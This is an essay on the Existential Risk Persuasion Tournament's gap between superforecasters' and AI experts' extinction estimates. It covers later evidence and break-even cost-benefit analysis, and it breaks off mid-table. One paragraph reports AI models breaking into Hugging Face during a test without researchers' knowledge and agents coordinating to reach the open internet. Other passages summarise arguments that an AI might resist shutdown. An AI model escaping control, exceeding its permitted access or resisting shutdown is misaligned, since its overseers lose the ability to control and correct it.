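# Whether the gap between superforecasters and experts on AI extinction risk changes any decision

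## What did the tournament ask, and what did each group answer?

Every estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction rests on judgment, because there are no past cases to calculate it from. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting methods, collected such judgments in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The participants were superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, and specialists in AI and other possible threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high.

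Governments, AI companies and research funders make choices that depend partly on the size of this risk, but an eightfold difference in the estimates does not necessarily change those choices. A safety measure inexpensive enough to be worthwhile at 0.38% is also worthwhile at 3%, and a sufficiently expensive one may not be worthwhile at either. The difference matters for decisions between these two cases, and it can be possible to identify them without settling which group is right.

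### The questions and the people

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world population below 5,000. The lesser outcome, catastrophe, was the death of at least 10% of the humans alive at the start of a five-year period, according to Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with the institute. At today's population, that means about 800 million deaths. Losing that share of humanity within five years may have no precedent. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, according to a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, but over decades. Extinction is much harder to bring about, since a nuclear war or a pandemic would probably leave survivors in bunkers or on remote islands. The same commentary suggests that participants may have ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction because an AI could deliberately hunt down such survivors.

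Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Hadshar's post with the institute on the AI results roughly swaps these figures, but its table lists answers from 88 superforecasters.) The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project selected the top 2% of its volunteers each year, called them superforecasters and had them work in teams. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had either been superforecasters in a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues or done very well in later contests run by the company Good Judgment Inc. Their record is mostly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics.

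"AI expert" is a vaguer title. The organisers found experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Two analysts then sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The AI group had about 30 people. The other experts specialised in different threats (14 of them in biological risk) or studied existential risk in general. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, wrote in an account reproduced by Astral Codex Ten that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

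Recruitment probably also favoured people who were already worried. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Williams expects the tournament's biorisk experts to be more concerned about catastrophe than attendees of an ordinary health-security conference. The AI experts were recruited through similar channels, so their 3% is not a reliable measure of what AI researchers at large believe.

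Participants worked through four stages. They first made individual forecasts and wrote down their reasons. Later the organisers put them into teams, and each team wrote a shared page with the best argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower figures, and the main points of disagreement. The published medians come from the final stage, after this discussion. Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

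Forecasters can be paid for accuracy on short-range questions after a year or two, but nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had described the general difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* a few months before the tournament opened: feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for every question with a date after 2030. Each forecaster gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the experts would say. Forecasters scored higher the closer these predictions were to each group's actual answers. Someone who believed the risk was 10% could score well by predicting that superforecasters would say 0.4% and AI experts 3%. Well-argued rationales could also win prizes.

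Reciprocal scoring directly measures how well people know others' opinions. It is informative about the future only if people who judge opinions well also judge events well. Hadshar notes that the evidence for this link comes from short-range forecasts and may not extend to long-range ones.

### The answers

The medians on AI, as Hadshar gives them, were as follows.

| Group | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
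|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| AI experts (29 on extinction, 30 on catastrophe) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 12% |

The ratio between the two groups' extinction estimates shrinks for later dates. The AI experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about eight times for 2100. More than nine-tenths of the risk the superforecasters see by 2100 falls after 2050, compared with somewhat under two-thirds for the experts, though subtracting one median from another gives only a rough guide. This difference in timing matters for any decision with a nearer horizon. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe considerably more likely than extinction, so presumably most of the disasters they had in mind would leave many people alive.

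The institute reports that the median expert put the risk from all threats combined at 6% for extinction by 2100 and 20% for catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. The experts were also more pessimistic about when humanity will die out. Williams, in a companion post, gives their median answer as the year 6261, compared with 15,000 for the superforecasters.

In percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. The ranking is less clear in ratios. The biorisk experts put extinction from pathogens at about 1% and the superforecasters at 0.012%, a factor of more than 80, although only seven biorisk experts answered that survey. The groups did agree to some extent on the order of the threats. Superforecasters put extinction from AI at about five times their figure for nuclear war (0.074%), and every type of expert, including those who specialised in neither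 field, thought AI more likely than pathogens to end humanity.

Doubt that powerful AI will arrive in time explains only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, or a transformation of similar depth. Among those who replied, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for AI experts. On this assumption, the experts' median was about six times the superforecasters' instead of nine, but the gap in percentage points grew from under two to five. The exact figures deserve little weight because the survey used slightly different wording from the tournament and included fewer than 25 AI experts. But the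 groups also gave similar forecasts of how well AI systems would perform on three standard tests by 2030, which again suggests that they did not disagree mainly about the rate of technical progress.

The arguments in the teams' pages, which Hadshar summarises, turned more on what advanced AI would do and whether people could stop it. Sceptics held that:

- killing everyone would pose extreme logistical problems, and an AI would have little reason to bear the cost of reaching millions of people in remote places
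- humans would defend themselves, and AI might strengthen security as well as weaken it
- governments would regulate dangerous systems, and nobody would hand them control of critical infrastructure

The more worried participants replied that an AI would have many possible means, including bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and that it might need to succeed only once. Even without malice, a system might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, or pursue its goal so hard that it used up resources humans depend on. They also expected people to give AI control over critical systems because that would be much more efficient.

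That some people in remote places would survive is a good argument against extinction as the tournament defined it, but it can't explain most of the disagreement. It counts for little against a catastrophe, which requires the death of only a tenth of humanity. If it were the main source of disagreement, the two groups would give similar probabilities for catastrophe and different ones for extinction. But the AI experts' probability for catastrophe is more than five times the superforecasters'.

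### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped that each group would learn from the other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share the best arguments. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, who revise their probabilities in proportion to the evidence, but less puzzling if people look mainly for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no early result can show they were wrong.

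In support, they observe that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The second finding is stronger evidence because it shows a clear error about something that can be checked. The first fits their explanation, but someone with good reasons to expect danger only after several decades would produce the same pattern.

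Participants offer more mundane reasons. McCluskey complains that the organisers spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions and asked everyone to work on at least 15. He would rather have focused on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Others, commenting under the institute's announcement, recall that a reply to a comment could take more than a week and that teams were made up largely of anonymous usernames. Many people also dropped out, with one commenter citing rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. These problems make the tournament a weaker test of whether argument can close the gap than four months of debate might suggest. However, the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and according to Astral Codex Ten they mostly kept their earlier views.

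Reciprocal scoring did separate the forecasters somewhat. In both groups, those who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the best-scoring fifth, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, both below the overall superforecaster median. Taken at face value this favours the lower number. But these are groups of 16 and five people, and Hadshar points out that the superforecasters owed their higher scores to predicting one another. They form a fairly small social circle that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Whether accuracy on nearer questions goes with a particular view of long-run risk is something the institute hopes to learn as more of the forecasts come due, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's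 *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Estimates varied much more within each group than between the two medians. Excluding zeros, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between five and eight superforecasters answered exactly zero on each of the extinction questions it covers, and that superforecasters gave most of the zeros. A zero can mean that the forecaster thought the event impossible or just rounded down.

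The AI experts' estimates for 2100 were closer together but still varied widely. Apart from two far lower answers, they were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, so some AI experts gave lower estimates than the median superforecaster. The 3% figure is the median of 29 answers, the fifteenth when they are ranked.

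## Has later evidence shown which number to trust?

If later evidence had discredited either the superforecasters or the AI experts, a decision-maker could use the other group's number and wouldn't need to know which choices differ between 0.38% and 3%. Since 2022, some of the tournament's short-range forecasts have come due, the institute has tried a second time to resolve the disagreement by argument, and researchers have asked other people similar questions in newer surveys.

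Waiting to see whether humanity survives would tell us very little about which number to trust, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* pointed out soon after the results came out. Survival until 2100 has a probability of 99.62% if the superforecasters are right and 97% if the AI experts are. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two numbers would reach 2100 only 50.7% confident in the lower estimate of extinction risk. Useful evidence therefore has to be indirect.

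### Forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared those answers with the forecasts. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. (The institute counts 172 questions in the whole tournament, presumably because it treats different dates as separate questions.)

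Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The questions did separate good forecasters from poor ones, because a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

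The groups differed more in accuracy on AI. Both expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
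|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four outcomes are evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better, but it is easy to overstate. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes would favour the experts by about 65 to one, but that is valid only if the outcomes are independent. They all followed from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

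Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off. These experts were presumably not the ones who answered the AI questions. Still, the comparison suggests caution about treating the AI results as proof of better judgment, since people who generally expect rapid technical change would forecast AI well and green technology badly.

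The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on short-range questions was related to their estimates of long-range extinction risk. A clear link would have been a reason to favour the number that the most accurate participants tended to give. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens an argument for the lower number based on the tournament's reciprocal scoring. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, but those who best predicted events did not consistently do so.

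Finding no correlation across 38 questions doesn't show that none exists. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Skilled forecasters have little chance to stand out on questions where such rules do well. The trend rule also can't be applied to human extinction, which has no past trend.

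The next large batch of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%, so if he does, that would be further substantial evidence that the experts were more accurate about the speed of AI progress.

### From capable AI to extinction

Suppose the superforecasters were badly wrong about the speed of AI. How much should their estimate of extinction rise? A simplified version of the forecast has three parts:

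P(extinction) = P(very capable AI) × P(it escapes control, given that it exists) × P(people fail to stop it from killing everyone, given that it escapes)

Test scores bear mainly on the first part. A forecaster can underestimate how soon AI will master mathematics and still be right that engineers will keep it under control, or that governments will react in time. Even predicting every test score correctly would not show that a forecaster is right about either.

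Even if the superforecasters fully accepted the experts' view of AI capabilities, their estimate would stay below 3%. When the institute asked them in a follow-up survey to assume AGI by 2070, their median rose to 1%, which closed only about a quarter of the gap.

The three parts are not fully independent, however. If powerful AI arrives early, researchers have less time to learn how to control it and governments have less time to prepare, which would raise the second and third probabilities too. An error about speed therefore somewhat affects the estimate of extinction risk. But the AI experts also underestimated progress, so to the extent that such errors matter, they are a reason to raise both numbers, not just to prefer the higher one.

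### Eight weeks of argument

Participants in the tournament had complained that its debates were slow and covered too many topics. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. They found the concerned experts through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

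The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video call for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

These numbers do not replace 0.38% and 3%. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap was bound to be wider than in the tournament. "Existential catastrophe" was also broader than extinction, since it included a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary mostly shared the concerned group's probabilities but thought extinction was perhaps five times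 less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

The failure to agree is still informative because poor engagement is unlikely to explain it. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Debate explains only part of the small change in estimates that did occur. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

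Rosenberg and colleagues put much of their work into finding cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. For each candidate question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and what they would believe about existential catastrophe if it was yes or no. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much closer each pair of opponents could expect their views to become once the answer was known.

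One of the best cruxes that would resolve by 2030 was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

The 5% is an average over both possible answers, so a particular answer could have a larger effect. To illustrate how informative the better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives some warning event a one-in-five chance. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate more than triples, to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 1%.

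The low figure is also less surprising than it looks because, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, people who knew of a question likely to remove most of their disagreement would probably disagree less already. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI both turned out to be weak cruxes. This fits the argument about test scores, since neither side expected such results to change their view of the risk much. Sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the concerned group's best questions tended to be about whether research on controlling AI was succeeding.

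At least one event of the kind sceptics said they would take seriously has since occurred. According to insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. METR and OpenAI later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Unlike test scores, this is evidence about whether AI can escape control. But it does not by itself show that the agents could sustain themselves and resist shutdown, as the crux required, and it happened after the latest survey of superforecasters and experts.

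The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to at least one of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population because of an AI with the wrong goals, and very low human well-being. Because the question changed both the time limit and the range of outcomes, we can't tell how much each contributed to the agreement. But the answers suggest that many sceptics considered the danger plausible and expected it to arrive later, with its probability spread over many centuries.

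Both groups also thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. If the sceptics raised their 90% to certainty and kept the rest of their reasoning the same, their estimate of catastrophe would rise by only about a ninth. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

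These dates reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. It is hard to see what evidence before 2030 would show which starting point is better. People's views were also partly social, since one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

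### The 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In the round of April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about when AGI would arrive. AGI here means AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median member of each group gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

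Superforecasters now expect that by 2028 AI will manage software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% reliability, while the experts expect this by 2030. Superforecasters who had answered nine months earlier also raised their estimates of AI's likely impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. The older pattern, in which experts expect more progress, has not entirely disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round on AI research in which the groups mostly agreed, but where they differed, the experts usually predicted more progress.

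If different expectations about AGI had been the main cause of the disagreement about risk, that disagreement should now be small. A further round in May and June 2026 asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, almost the same definition as in the tournament. The Bloomberg article gives the medians for both superforecasters and experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) confirms the experts' figures for 2050 and 2100.

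| AI catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Panel, 2026 | 2.4% | 5% | 2.1 |

The gap has narrowed, mostly because the experts' estimate is lower, while the superforecasters' has hardly changed. The experts' estimate probably fell because the later survey asked a different and broader set of experts, whereas the tournament recruited many of its experts from circles already concerned about AI. The drop therefore doesn't show that experts have become less worried. It is a reason to doubt that 3% represents expert opinion, although it doesn't show that the people who gave that estimate were wrong.

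The panel's main question about deaths on this scale was about catastrophe, not extinction. If extinction made up the same share of catastrophe as it did in each group's tournament medians, the 2026 answers would imply extinction risks of about 0.4% for superforecasters and 1.3% for experts. These figures are calculated from the panel's answers, and its members may not agree with them. They suggest that the superforecasters' tournament number is still closer to what superforecasters believe than one might expect after four years of unexpectedly rapid progress.

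Superforecasters also think AI will probably cause serious harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster saw a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts' figure was lower, at 62%. The groups disagree about whether harm could grow from there to hundreds of millions of deaths. Some panellists expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules before harm reached that scale.

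The speed of AI progress still affects these forecasts. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed fast enough to match or surpass the best humans in both mental and physical tasks. Forecasters who were otherwise optimistic agreed with pessimists that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. This is probably the best reason to think past errors about capabilities should affect estimates of extinction risk.

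Other recent estimates are higher but harder to compare. In September 2026 the institute began publishing the median forecast of four leading AI models, which was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. AI models have recently matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting tests, but those results, like the superforecasters' own record, do not show skill at judging events many decades away. The models' forecasts may also partly reflect opinions in their training text.

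Some newer estimates do cover extinction. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey in which researchers' median estimate for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of them gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. Disempowerment could leave everyone alive, so the survey does not measure extinction alone. None of these estimates comes with a record of accuracy on comparable questions.

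### How far confidence can shift

Perhaps the right response is to reject both numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its authors republished in 2026, argues that such estimates don't come from any tested model or method and can be little more than guesses. The accuracy study partly supports this, because accuracy on short-range questions did not show whose long-range estimates to believe. But the objection applies equally to the superforecasters and the AI experts, so it gives no reason to replace 0.38% with 3%, or the reverse.

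The best argument for moving towards the higher number is the experts' better record on AI progress. On average, they gave the four AI outcomes about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two groups, and treated this as a single piece of evidence about which to trust on extinction, would become about 71% confident in the experts and 29% in the superforecasters. Those figures are generous to the experts because they assume that skill at predicting capabilities carries over fully to predicting whether people keep control. Reaching 95% confidence in the experts would require evidence favouring them by about 19 to one, and nothing since 2022 comes close. A decision-maker can reasonably give the experts' 3% more weight than before, but still has to consider what to do if the superforecasters' 0.38% is nearer the truth.

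## When does a difference between two probabilities change a decision?

A decision-maker who can't tell which number is right can still work out how large the risk would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. When US agencies can't quantify a benefit of a regulation, they similarly ask how large it would have to be to justify the costs. Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, describes this practice, known as break-even analysis, and considers it most useful when the agency can name a lower or upper bound. With extinction from AI, the unknown quantity is the probability, and the two numbers can serve as provisional bounds, although many forecasters gave answers outside them.

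### The break-even probability

Suppose a measure costs C, and the probability of extinction without it is p. The measure removes a fraction r of that risk, its relative risk reduction, so a measure that cuts the risk from 3% to 2.7% has an r of 10%. Let S, the stake, be the value of preventing an extinction that would otherwise be certain. The expected benefit of the measure is p × r × S, and the measure pays if

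p × r × S > C

Dividing both sides by r × S gives the break-even probability, at which benefit and cost are equal:

p* = C / (r × S)

The measure is worthwhile exactly when p is above p*. Moving from 0.38% to 3% therefore changes the decision only if p* lies between those two numbers.

The experts' 3% is 7.9 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, so a measure's expected benefit is also 7.9 times as large under the experts' estimate. A measure whose benefit is twice its cost at 0.38% is worth adopting under both estimates, and one that costs ten times its benefit at 0.38% is worth adopting under neither. The gap changes the decision only when the cost is between 1 and 7.9 times the benefit at 0.38%.

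Possible measures differ enormously in cost and effect, so even a gap this wide may leave most decisions unchanged. If their break-even probabilities were spread evenly, by order of magnitude, from one in a million to certainty, the gap would change the decision on about 15% of them. The share is probably higher among the measures people actually argue about, because people rarely spend long debating the ones that are obviously worthwhile or obviously too expensive.

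Disagreement among the AI experts affects more decisions than the gap between their median and the superforecasters' median. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a quarter of the experts put the risk at 0.25% or less and a quarter put it at 12% or more. The second figure is 48 times the first. Relying on an AI expert instead of a superforecaster could therefore change a decision in either direction, depending on the expert.

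### How well do we know r and S?

An eightfold error in r or S changes the result as much as an eightfold error in p. Errors of that size are easy to make. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley value one package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI at $646 billion on cautious assumptions and at about $8 trillion, more than 12 times as much, on assumptions they find more reasonable. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the package reduces risk five times as much, and the rest comes from a higher value for each life saved and a lower discount rate.

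For AI, r is especially hard to estimate because nobody has seen a measure prevent an extinction. Sunstein (2014) discusses regulations whose possible benefits and costs cover a wide range, when regulators can't say how likely each value is. Research on controlling AI seems to be such a case. It might remove a tenth of the risk, or a thousandth, or even add to the risk by helping companies build more powerful systems sooner.

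People who disagree about p may also disagree about r. Suppose an AI expert thinks advanced AI is very hard to control, and so expects a research programme to remove only 2% of a 3% risk. A superforecaster who thinks the problem is easier might expect the programme to remove 10% of a 0.38% risk. The expert then expects the programme to lower the probability of extinction by 0.06 percentage points, and the superforecaster expects it to lower it by 0.038. Their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about eight, but their estimates of the programme's benefit differ by a factor of only about 1.6. The difference in benefit could equally be more than eightfold, if the superforecaster expected companies to solve the problem without the programme.

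It therefore matters whether someone states a measure's effect in percentage points or as a fraction of the risk. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about 26% of the superforecasters' risk estimate but only 3.3% of the experts'. Two people who agree on the cut in percentage points agree on the benefit, even if their estimates of p differ.

The probability in the formula also has to be the risk if nobody takes the measure. A reader's comment under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of asteroids. If people were sure to divert any large asteroid, the chance of extinction from one would be close to zero, but diverting asteroids would still be necessary. A measure's benefit also depends on which other measures are already in place. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered disease with a 10% chance of spreading widely and a 10%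 chance of destroying civilisation if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Halving the first chance removes half a percentage point. Halving the second chance afterwards removes only a quarter of a point, although it would have removed half a point on its own.

### Putting a value on the stake

To compare lives with costs, regulators use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small improvements in safety. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to reduce their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly in surveys.

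A value of $10 million is easy to calculate with but somewhat low. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with figures that took effect in March 2026) lists a value of $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025, an increase due to higher prices and incomes. Using the 2025 figure would raise S by 42% and lower every break-even probability by about 30%.

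For illustration only, if we value the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each, S is $3,400 trillion, more than 100 times what the US economy produces in a year. The expected loss from extinction, p × S, is then about $13 trillion at 0.38% and $102 trillion at 3%. We can calculate how large r would have to be for measures of different costs to break even, rather than assume a value for it.

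| Cost of the measure | r needed at 0.38% | r needed at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| $3 trillion | 23% | 2.9% |
| $16 trillion | 124% (impossible) | 16% |

A measure costing $10 billion, or about $30 per American, is worthwhile even at the superforecasters' lower probability if it removes at least 0.08% of the extinction risk. Using the experts' probability instead changes the decision only if the measure removes between 0.01% and 0.08% of the risk, and hardly anyone could estimate its effect that precisely. People are more likely to disagree about whether the measure works at all. If it has no effect or increases the risk, it isn't worthwhile at either probability.

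For a measure costing $3 trillion, about 1% of US output every year for ten years, the choice of probability matters much more. If r is 10%, the break-even probability is 0.88%, and switching from one group's forecast to the other's reverses the decision. But the break-even probability is very sensitive to r, rising to about 2.9% if r is 3% and falling to about 0.29% if r is 30%. A tenfold uncertainty about how well the measure works affects the decision as much as the whole disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts. Someone deciding whether to fund the measure might learn more from studying it than from studying the forecasts.

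Shulman and Thornley cite an early estimate that the Covid pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If the extinction risk is 0.38%, a measure that costs this much would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely, because the expected loss is only $13 trillion. If the risk is 3%, the measure would be worthwhile if it removed about a sixth of the risk. Measures that cost more than $102 trillion would not be worthwhile at either probability.

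These figures are probably too generous for the most expensive measures. The value of a statistical life is estimated from what people pay to reduce small risks, which they can do without giving up much else. At the same rate, removing a 3% risk would be worth $300,000 to each American, including children, and most families could not pay that. People would presumably pay less per unit of safety as the total cost rose, so S is less reliable for a measure costing trillions than for one costing billions.

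### What the illustration leaves out

The calculation counts a death in 2090 as heavily as one tomorrow, but US agencies normally discount later benefits. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the Biden administration replaced the older rates of 3% and 7% with a single rate of 2% in 2023, and that the Trump administration has since restored the older guidance. At 2%, preventing a death 50 years from now counts 37% as much as preventing one today. At 3% it counts 23% as much, and at 7% about 3.4%. Choosing 2% instead of 7% changes S by a factor of 11, which is more than the gap between the two probabilities. Discounting has less effect if agencies also assume that people will value their lives more as incomes grow.

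Discounting also widens the gap, because the superforecasters expect a larger share of the risk to come late in the century than the experts do. If all the risk before 2050 fell in 2038 and the rest in 2075, a 3% discount rate would increase the difference from eightfold to roughly twelvefold.

S also depends on whether a government counts people who don't yet exist. Many Americans alive today will die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century, and its victims would include people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were alive in 2025. That share would be far lower for a catastrophe in 2080, so a government that counted only its present citizens would have a smaller S for later dangers.

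The illustration counts only Americans, but other countries would benefit from preventing extinction too. If each government counts only its own people, S differs greatly between them. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection in the online comments on *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. The United Kingdom has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and by his estimate its government uses about a fifth of the American value per life, so its S is around 25 times smaller. A measure that is clearly worthwhile for the United States under both probabilities could be worthwhile for Britain under only one, or under neither. Thornley replied that countries could share the cost, while Ord pointed out that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

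A measure may also have benefits that don't depend on extinction. If those benefits are worth B, the break-even probability becomes (C − B) / (r × S). Suppose the $3 trillion measure has an r of 10% and also prevents $2 trillion of ordinary damage from cyberattacks or accidents. Its break-even probability falls from 0.88% to 0.29%, and the gap between the two forecasts no longer changes the decision. If B is at least as large as C, the measure is worthwhile even if there is no risk of extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* recommends that governments look for policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Hidden costs, such as delaying useful AI, belong in C and raise the break-even probability.

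### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If that counts as a loss, S could be far larger than the value of the lives of people alive today. The table shows the break-even probability for the same three measures, assuming each removes 10% of the risk.

| Cost of the measure | Present Americans only | S ten times larger | S 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
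| $10 billion | 0.003% | 0.0003% | 0.00003% |
| $3 trillion | 0.88% | 0.088% | 0.0088% |
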